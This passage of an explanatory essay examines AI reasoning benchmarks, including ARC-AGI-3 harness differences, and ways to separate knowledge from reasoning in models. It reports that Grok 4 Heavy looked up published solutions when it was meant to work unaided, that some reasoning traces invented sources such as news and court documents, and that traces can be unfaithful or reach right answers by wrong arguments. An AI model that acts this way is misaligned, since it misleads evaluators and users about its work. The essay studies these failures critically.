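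ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol means within the puzzle. More than 400 people without special training tried the tasks. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average person's score as 60 per cent.

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid tasks with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out by trial and error what the keys do, which object it controls and how to win. Later levels combine the same ideas in harder ways, so the player has to use what it learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

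Trial and error could eventually solve many games, so ARC Prize also scores how few actions a player needs. For each completed level,

score = (*h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. ARC Prize caps the score for very short solutions, gives later levels more weight and awards nothing for unfinished ones. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

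Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes inefficient play look worse than the ratio alone would. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as a person would score only 11 per cent. The near-zero scores at launch still show that models completed very little, because ARC Prize stopped each attempt at about five times the human number of actions, and even a level finished at that limit would have earned about 4 per cent.

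### Scores for people and models

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the two grid benchmarks were nearly saturated by July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for the games.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
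| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 41% (low effort) | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC Prize compares these scores with a human figure of 100 per cent, which means only that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35.

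The baseline for the number of actions also comes only from people who completed the level. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" for reasons like these. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize publishes its criteria and it makes sense to check that people can solve a game before using it to test a model. But a score of 100 per cent is well above what an average person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for the official scores, are harder for people as well as models.

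Low scores may also have had causes other than poor reasoning, since a person sees a picture while a model reads thousands of numbers per turn. ARC Prize argues that this difference did not hold models back. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a specially built harness (the software around a model that sets its tools and memory). On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness, so the argument covers only some of the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that scores depend on perception and not on planning.

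### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. The games were the same, but the model could remember different things between moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model writes visible notes and chooses what to carry forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

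| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. So it was capable of working out most of the games it failed in the Standard harness. It failed them because it did not write down enough of what it had learned or could not use its notes well.

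This may also explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. A model without private reasoning has to write any working in its visible reply, and it can carry that reply forward. ARC Prize does not test this explanation.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, the model scored 38.3 per cent and produced about a sixth as much text.

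The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models because they are all tested under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

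The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format.

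### Tiny networks and the value of practice

The strongest evidence that the grid puzzles need little knowledge comes from very small networks trained only on puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 7 million parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. It guesses the output grid, then revises its guess up to 16 times, updating an internal working state before each revision. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

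CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague, is smaller still, with 76,000 adjustable numbers and no training before the test. It starts a new network from random values for each puzzle and searches for the most compact description that accounts for the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a home graphics card. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, about the same share as the winner of the 2020 contest, and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

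Neither network contains any information about history, chemistry or English, so many of these puzzles can be solved without a large store of facts. In that respect, Chollet's design worked. But the results also show that an ARC-AGI-1 score is a poor measure of general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent, slightly above o3's 41 per cent at low effort, though the two may not have been tested on exactly the same puzzles. Yet o3 could also write programs and answer questions about medicine, which the Tiny Recursive Model could not. Both small networks also did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, so what they learned was not enough for puzzles with more steps.

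Large models can also benefit from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or saying that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC tasks use for those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

This is convincing evidence that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen any of the private test puzzles, since the public puzzles and their colours are widely available online. ARC Prize believes that familiarity was helping models on both grid benchmarks, but says it doesn't know how much, or whether the companies had trained for the benchmarks on purpose. Researchers could get a rough idea of how much familiarity helps by renumbering the colours at random, or moving the puzzles onto a hexagonal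 grid, and checking whether scores fall.

A developer can also manufacture practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it try to solve them.
3. Use a program to check the answers.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat with the improved model.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so most private test puzzles will resemble something the model has practised, even if none of them has leaked. In the invented puzzle above, a newcomer has to think of the idea that one shape can recolour another. A model that has practised on a thousand puzzles with that idea only has to recognise it, just as Ben recognised a use for Fermat's theorem. The puzzle still needs no knowledge from books, but part of the model's score now comes from grid rules it learned in training.

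Practice of this kind is open and legitimate in ARC Prize's own contests. NVIDIA's NVARC team won in 2025 with a score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, using synthetic puzzles and a model with 4 billion parameters. Such practice becomes a problem when people use the score to measure how well a model handles something new. The gain may be another case of shallow generalisation, extending to unseen grid puzzles but little else.

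ARC-AGI-3 has several defences against this. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones rely on mostly different ideas. The designers also checked that the games were not too similar. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The official leaderboard leaves out systems built specially for the benchmark.

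These defences can't rule out private practice, since any large company could pay for thousands of similar games and ARC Prize can't inspect its training data. The best score in the provider-neutral test rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months. The score alone doesn't show whether that rise came from better general learning or from practice on similar games.

### Word puzzles and invented rules

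Some benchmarks in ordinary language also try to avoid specialist knowledge. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) collects 594 puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle on the American radio network NPR, which gives listeners several days to send in an answer. One puzzle asks for a seven-letter food that turns into two words with similar meanings when its first letter moves to fifth place. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet". Finding it can take a long time, but anyone can check it in seconds.

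Such puzzles need plenty of general knowledge, including vocabulary, place names and films. But most adults who grew up in the United States have that knowledge, so a model's training data gives it less of an advantage over them than on a graduate science test. The model still has some advantage, because it can probably list more seven-letter foods than most listeners can.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest in early 2025, with 61 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45 per cent with reasoning switched on and 18 per cent with it off. The model had learned the same things in both cases, so the extra reasoning must have helped, although it may have done so partly by letting the model recall more candidate words.

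Differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-4.5, a very large model that did not reason at length, scored 30 per cent, well above Claude without reasoning. The researchers attribute o1's lead over models with similar GPQA scores to better general knowledge. All these models are now old, so the scores don't measure current systems.

The puzzles and answers are also in public transcripts, so later models may have trained on them. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 19 new puzzles in the same style because researchers had already tested models on the existing ones.

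*KOR-Bench* (2024) instead uses items that supply new rules for the solver to use. For example, an item might define *a* ◇ *b* as 3*a* − *b* and ask for 4 ◇ 5, which is 7. Nobody can have read about an operation the examiner just made up, and if the items leak, the examiner can make up another.

The weakness of this design is that following a stated rule may take very little reasoning. Calculating 4 ◇ 5 has as little depth as long division. A better question would be what *x* ◇ (*x* ◇ 2) equals for different values of *x*. A solver who tries a few might notice that the answer is always 2, then prove it by writing 3*x* − (3*x* − 2) = 2. This question has more depth, but it also requires the solver to already know some algebra.

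The radio puzzles test how well a solver can search common knowledge, while puzzles with invented rules mainly test deduction from the information provided. Unlike both, the ARC grids require the solver to infer a hidden rule from examples. A model could therefore do well on one kind of puzzle and badly on another.

### Learning something new and doing science

According to Chollet, the ARC puzzles isolate the ability to learn something new. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that removing cultural knowledge leaves abstract reasoning. People who came to ARC Prize's testing centre had never seen the games and had to learn them on the spot. A system that can do the same has shown that it can learn something new, which a correct answer about the treatment for pesticide poisoning does not show.

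The series also has a good record of detecting real changes in models. Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1 regardless of size, and scores rose when models began to reason at length. A benchmark that mostly rewarded knowledge would have shown steady progress and might not have revealed this change.

ARC Prize claims that reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject in AI models but not in people. The claim about people is too strong. A mathematician who has never studied algebraic geometry can't reason very far in it, no matter how good she is at puzzles.

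The main objection to grid puzzles is that they leave out much of the reasoning that scientists do. A scientist has to decide which of thousands of known results matters to a problem, check that its conditions hold, and combine it with others. Puzzles that need little knowledge don't test this ability to choose and use it.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol gives this objection some support. The company says the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Yet the model did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, it scored below the company's estimate for an average person on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in playing down a poor score, and solving one conjecture doesn't show how reliably a model does mathematics. But if the account is right, a model can be worse than ordinary people at learning simple games and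 still solve an open mathematical problem.

A model can also solve puzzles without being able to answer knowledge questions. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, can solve grid puzzles but can't read a question about science. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside games. If a model does well on unfamiliar puzzles but fails an unfamiliar chemistry problem, the puzzle score can't show whether it lacks a fact or has the fact but doesn't recognize that it applies.

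## Watching how the model reaches its answers

A model can fail a question because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't use one it has. To find out which, researchers can change what they give the model, ask experts to read its working, or measure activity inside the network while it answers.

### Changing one resource at a time

The simplest experiments keep the questions fixed and change one resource.

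| Comparison | What a large gain suggests | What little or no gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Little or much time to think | The answer takes several steps, or the model needs time to recall something | The model knows the answer at once, or can't reach it at all |
| Needed facts withheld or supplied | Missing or unrecalled knowledge held the model back | The model already had the facts, or couldn't use them |
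| Search off or on | The same, unless the search turned up the answer itself | The same |
| Small or large model of one family | The questions may reward stored facts, because larger models usually store more | Stored facts were probably not the obstacle |

On the earlier question about the remainder when 2<sup>100</sup> is divided by 101, a model that can recall Fermat's little theorem can answer immediately, so more time doesn't help. A model that can't recall it needs time to find another method, and would need much less if it were given the theorem. The two models can therefore be told apart by how much they gain from extra time and from being given the theorem, even if both end up with the right answer.

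### More time to think

Researchers can vary a model's thinking time by turning its reasoning trace on or off, or by changing the limit on the trace's length. Knowing whether thinking helps with a question may not be enough to tell whether the question needs reasoning or only knowledge.

Early results fitted this rule well. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, first released in September 2024, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) pooled results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They compared direct answers with chain of thought, in which a prompt asks the model to write out its steps. Writing out the steps helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

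That result is out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at length, and thinking helps many of those models with plain facts too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports tests of models without search on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA asks for single facts, such as the year in which a computer scientist received an award. FRAMES asks questions that combine facts, such as who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

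| Model | SimpleQA, thinking off | SimpleQA, thinking on | FRAMES, thinking off | FRAMES, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

SimpleQA questions don't require working anything out, yet GPT-5 got twice as many right when it could think, so the simple rule would count SimpleQA as a test of reasoning.

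Much of the larger gain on FRAMES, 50 points, came from GPT-5 attempting more questions when it could think. The prompt told most of the models, including GPT-5, to answer only when sure, and GPT-5 without thinking declined three quarters of the FRAMES questions. It got 58 per cent of the ones it attempted right, compared with 81 per cent with thinking. On SimpleQA, its success rate on attempted questions rose from 45 to 74 per cent with thinking, which is better evidence that it recalled more.

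Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred tokens of thinking. Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the trace in 14 reasoning models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. The traces of o4-mini grew more than eightfold while its accuracy barely changed. Longer thinking sometimes made models worse, because they began to answer questions they had previously declined and usually got them wrong. When asked about the award, the open model gpt-oss-20b first switched between several years and declined to answer. With more thinking, it settled on 2005, which was wrong.

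In theory, more computation should help only up to a point on questions that test recall. If nothing in a question helps a solver infer the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, the only information about the answer is what the model retained from training. More computation can help the model retrieve that information but can't add to it. In a mathematics problem, however, the question and a few general rules may determine the answer completely, so more computation can lead to the answer with very little stored knowledge.

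Researchers may learn more from plotting a model's score against the length of its reasoning trace than from comparing its scores with thinking on and off. If the model is retrieving facts, its score should jump after a little thinking and then level off. A score that keeps rising as the trace gets longer is harder to explain by retrieval alone. But a score can also level off because the model has finished a short piece of reasoning, or because the remaining questions are too hard for it.

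### Thinking as a way of remembering

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model would need to think to recall one fact. They tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Their questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

Researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be correct. This shows whether a model is unlikely to recall a fact or practically unable to. All three models recalled more facts with thinking on, and the advantage often grew as *k* increased. In some cases the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled. About 10 per cent of SimpleQA-Verified questions needed several steps. Thinking did not clearly help more on these than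 on the rest, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

Part of the effect came from the length of the reasoning rather than its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original trace, then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with filler. On EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Printing the sentence once helped less, so the gain came at least partly from the extra length and not just from being in reasoning mode. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens give it more computation before it answers.

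Meaningless filler text never recovered the full benefit of real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified it began to help less beyond about 2,000 tokens. The rest of the benefit seems to have come from related facts the model recalled while reasoning. For example, the model couldn't correctly name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit and helped much more than filler of similar length.

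This kind of recall is common in the leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve. Frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts directly, but only 11 to 12 per cent when they could think. Comparing scores with thinking on and off can also understate how much thinking can help recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recalling facts by default, and that further training improves it.

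A gain from thinking time is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark tests reasoning.

### Supplying the facts

To deal with this confound, researchers can write down the facts needed to solve each item, without the answer, and run the model with and without those facts, both with thinking and without it. The figures below are invented, and the two benchmarks differ only in the last column.

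| Benchmark | Neither | Thinking only | Facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 48% | 75% |

Thinking adds 20 points on both benchmarks when the model has to recall the facts itself. When the model is given the facts, thinking adds only 4 points on benchmark A, so most of the original 20 points probably came from recall. On benchmark B it adds 27 points, which recall of those facts can't explain. Benchmark B is therefore the better test of reasoning, but comparing scores with thinking on and off wouldn't show this unless the model was given the facts.

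Gekhman and colleagues' experiment is close to this design, but their facts came from the model's own traces, so the list contained only what the model could already recall. A list written by an expert could also contain facts the model never learned.

Supplying a fact also hints that it is relevant, so someone who receives Fermat's little theorem along with the question about 2<sup>100</sup> no longer has to work that out. A fairer version would mix the theorem with twenty others from the same textbook. If the model succeeds when it gets the theorem alone but fails when it gets all twenty-one, it has trouble picking out the relevant one. The test also needs a control list of the same length with no useful facts, because even meaningless text can raise the score.

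### Humanity's Last Exam with and without search

Writing out the facts for every item would take far too long for benchmarks with thousands of specialist questions, but search is a faster substitute. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a natural candidate because its expert-level academic questions span many fields and have answers that are easy to check.

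Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on the exam without search and 52 per cent with it. The 12-point gain may understate the effect of missing knowledge, because searching may also have made the model fail some questions that it got right without search, as can happen with rewritten items. Not all of the remaining 48 per cent are failures of reasoning, because a fact can be hard to find or missing from the web.

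Search can also lead a model to published write-ups of the test problems themselves. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that Grok 4 Heavy, a 2025 xAI system that ran several copies of Grok 4 in parallel, often found them when it was meant to solve the problems unaided. The paper also criticises xAI for reporting competition scores with a programming tool switched on, because contestants are meant to work by hand. Such a tool can remove the need for reasoning without adding any knowledge. One competition problem asks how many triples of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* from 1 to 3<sup>6</sup> make *a*<sup>3</sup> + *b*<sup>3</sup> + *c*<sup>3</sup> a multiple of 3<sup>7</sup>. A short program can count them, but without the tool Grok 4 got the answer right in only 2 of 100 attempts.

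For a useful comparison, evaluators can therefore turn on only search, log the pages the model opens, and count separately the questions whose answers it finds ready-made. They can also use the log to see where the model failed. On a problem from one mathematician's research, Grok 4 used search to find the formulas it needed, which were so obscure that she thought even experts might not know them, but it then miscalculated the final answer.

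### Larger models of the same family

Larger models can store more facts, so if scores on a benchmark rise steeply with model size, the benchmark may depend heavily on knowledge. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric groups, then compared 16 open models on them. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more reliably with size than reasoning scores did. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the largest model scored substantially higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning.

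Their detailed results make this example less clear. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, beat the one with 4 billion by an average of about 14 points on the ten knowledge tests and about 17 points on the eight mathematics tests, all of which belong to the reasoning group. Since the overall gain in reasoning was modest, the other tests in that group, which include commonsense questions and reading comprehension, must have improved less. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise steeply with model size even if it mostly requires calculation.

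Wang and colleagues also warn that size varies with training data, architecture and later tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that greater size improves what models store more than what they can retrieve, which supports the general idea. But model size is the weakest of this section's comparisons as evidence about any particular benchmark.

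Wang and colleagues also removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. Across six models, two benchmarks and two styles of prompt, the median drop in accuracy was about 35 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. The models had evidently relied on seeing the right answer among the options, even on MathQA, where they could have calculated it. But people also find it harder to reject every option than to pick a familiar one, and the study has no human scores to show how much harder.

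### Mathematicians read the working

Experts can read a model's reasoning trace as a teacher reads a student's working. The most detailed study of this kind on a hard benchmark is *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, Epoch AI, June 2025). Fourteen mathematicians read 29 traces that OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced while working on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. OpenAI supplied the raw traces, which outsiders can't normally see.

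The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. They rated how well it used relevant mathematical results from 1 to 5, and gave about 66 per cent of the traces at least a 3. The model often found the right theorems even when a problem's author had deliberately hidden the connection. One reader remarked that the model wasn't held back by its general knowledge or its understanding of the question.

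They were much less impressed with how it used that knowledge. One called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", meaning that it tried small experiments, spotted patterns and moved on without precise arguments. In one trace it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", which means reaching an answer without all the intended reasoning. A substantial minority of the 13 correct traces involved some cheesing, but more than half received the top rating, which meant no cheesing.

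The reviewers thought the model's most serious limitation was its lack of creativity and depth. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name many results but hasn't absorbed them. Another said that it had a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out, whereas a professional in the field would have tried to look at the problem differently. Litt similarly described models that recall a closely related result and add a step or two.

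Around 75 per cent of the traces contained hallucinations, mostly misremembered terms and formulas. The model also tried to fetch pages from web addresses that did not exist. Since only about 7 of the 29 traces were free of hallucinations, at least 6 of the 13 correct answers must have come from traces that contained some. So an error in the working did not always lead to a wrong answer, perhaps because the model corrected it later or never relied on it. On simple factual questions, however, Gekhman and colleagues found that invented facts made a right answer less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for traces with at least one false statement. A smaller gap remained when they compared traces for the same question.

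The study covers only 29 traces, all from one model from early 2025, so the 66 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points. OpenAI ran the model on a subset of problems and Epoch did not receive every trace, so 13 out of 29 is not an estimate of the model's FrontierMath score. Some readers also judged traces for problems they had written, which gave them a particular solution to look for.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

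Epoch AI later asked pairs of mathematicians to try out Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The mathematicians relied more on conversations with the models and the models' written solutions than on raw reasoning traces. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation and Google paid for the Deep Think one, on the same terms.

Both evaluations used a problem in which the parabola *y* = *x*<sup>2</sup> − 4 is rotated 60 degrees anticlockwise about the origin, and the solver must find where it crosses the original parabola in the lower right quadrant. Grok 4 applied the rotation formula, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation. A solver could instead notice that, because the parabola is symmetrical, rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*. The crossing point must lie on that line, so the solver only has to solve the quadratic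 *x*<sup>2</sup> + √3*x* − 4 = 0.

Both routes are correct and neither needs obscure knowledge, but only the second requires an observation about the shape. Epoch AI found that Grok 4 consistently preferred long calculations of the first kind. For a probability question about a hexagon, it set up an integral over four variables, while the reference solution built the answer from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4's most impressive partial proof in an American olympiad used Gabriel graphs, an established topic that probably no contestant knew. Epoch AI judged that Deep Think approached geometry more conceptually but was still limited in creativity.

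The mathematicians' comments were similar for both models. Bartosz Naskręcki praised Grok 4's literature searches but found its justifications "full of gaps", and said some of its proofs looked convincing but were wrong. Greta Panova found that Grok 4 glossed over arguments that needed careful explanation in words. Dan Romik was impressed with Deep Think's grasp of subtle concepts, but thought it lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good human mathematician. Paata Ivanisvili tested Deep Think on eight problems from his research, and in six, it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result.

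A 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a snail called Turbo is the clearest case for reading a model's working. The snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no column hides more than one, and the snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster. The question is how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. Going straight down one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, but a clever strategy guarantees success in 3.

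Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four out of ten attempts, but its argument was completely wrong each time. It proposed going down two neighbouring columns and then claimed that a third attempt must succeed, which fails when the two monsters are diagonally adjacent. Grok 4 also reached 3 several times with an invalid strategy. A benchmark that checked only the final answer would have given Deep Think 40 per cent on this problem.

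The problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended, so the model may have remembered the answer and produced an argument to fit it. It could also have guessed that two exploratory attempts were enough. The stack-sorting problem from FrontierMath's public samples can also be solved without the intended reasoning. When Deep Think did not recall the published formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating.

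These readings describe models from 2025. The conclusion that models know a lot and invent little was well supported at the time, but it came before the 2026 solutions to open problems and should not be applied to current systems without new readings. The method is still useful for newer models, because a leaderboard gives the same credit for a right answer whether the argument behind it is right or wrong.

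### What a trace may leave out

A trace shows how a model reached its answer only if the trace is faithful, meaning that its text matches the model's computation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prioritize checking for faithfulness.

The filler experiment shows that a model's reasoning text can fail to reveal the computation that produced its answer. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples, the question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, but the trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Repeated filler of similar length also led to the correct answer.

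A trace can also describe events that never took place. One of Zhao and colleagues' questions asked for the amount of a bond at a Florida jail in 2006. According to the summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million. The model had no access to any of them during the test, and the correct figure was $3,000. A reader who believed the trace would think the model had checked these sources.

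Training doesn't specifically reward a model for describing its own reasoning accurately. The model learns to write text that tends to precede correct answers, and text can help by adding computation or prompting recall without explaining anything. The network also does a lot of computation between one token and the next, so it may recognise a problem and choose a theorem before writing any justification. A derivation in the trace might have led the model to the theorem, or the model might have chosen the theorem first and written the derivation to match.

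If every step of a written proof is valid, the proof is valid, but how the model found it remains uncertain, including whether it discovered an idea or remembered it. To test whether a step mattered, researchers can edit the trace and let the model continue from the edit. If they change an intermediate result from 14 to 15 and the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the error or never depended on the step.

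### Measurements inside the network

In principle, internal measurements avoid the problem of unfaithful text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Earlier research had linked lower and middle layers to stored facts and upper layers to some kinds of calculation, so Wang and colleagues asked whether knowledge and reasoning benchmarks produce different patterns in an unmodified model.

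All 16 models took the 24 benchmarks, but the internal measurements covered far fewer. For the broadest one, the researchers fed questions from all 24 benchmarks into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and recorded its state before it produced any answer. One quantity was attention entropy. At each layer the model spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, and if token *j* receives a share *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, the entropy is

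*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*j*</sub> log *p*<sub>*j*</sub>.

*H* is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and is highest when every token gets an equal share. The other quantity was activation sparsity, the proportion of numbers in a layer's output that are close to zero.

Neither separated the two groups of benchmarks cleanly. The benchmarks differed most clearly in the sparsity of the lowest layers, but the groups overlapped, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Much of the variation came from how the questions ended, which a less careful study could easily have mistaken for a sign of reasoning. When the researchers added the word "Answer:" to every question, the benchmarks moved closer together and their order changed considerably.

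Wang and colleagues also measured attention while the model wrote its answers to three benchmarks. Its attention entropy fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones, especially in the lower and upper layers. This pattern held for a science benchmark as well as for mathematics and logic, so larger fluctuations may indicate a wrong answer but don't distinguish recall from reasoning.

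The two groups did differ in how early the answer became available. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct letter for a multiple-choice question from the model's internal state just before it answered. They tested two benchmarks from each group on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the best result for Qwen, measured as the gain over always guessing the most common letter.

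| Benchmark | Group | Gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedicine) | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA (word problems) | Reasoning | 11 points |

In the other two models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, the probe did little better than guessing on LogiQA and MathQA. The two groups had different prompts at first, but the gap remained when the researchers ran every benchmark with both prompts.

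This is roughly what one would expect if the model looks up the answer to a factual question while reading the question, but works out the answer to a mathematical one as it writes. The MathQA scores are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B got 38.6 per cent right with a standard prompt and 83.3 per cent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Across all 16 models, step-by-step prompts raised the average reasoning score in 14 but the average knowledge score in only 9, and the typical change in the knowledge score was close to zero.

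Still, four benchmarks are very few, and in Qwen the gap between BioMixQA and LogiQA is only 4 points. SciQ stands out mainly because it is easy. The model answered 94.7 per cent of SciQ questions correctly, so its internal state usually contained a right answer for the probe to find. A test of hard factual questions and easy reasoning questions might give quite different results.

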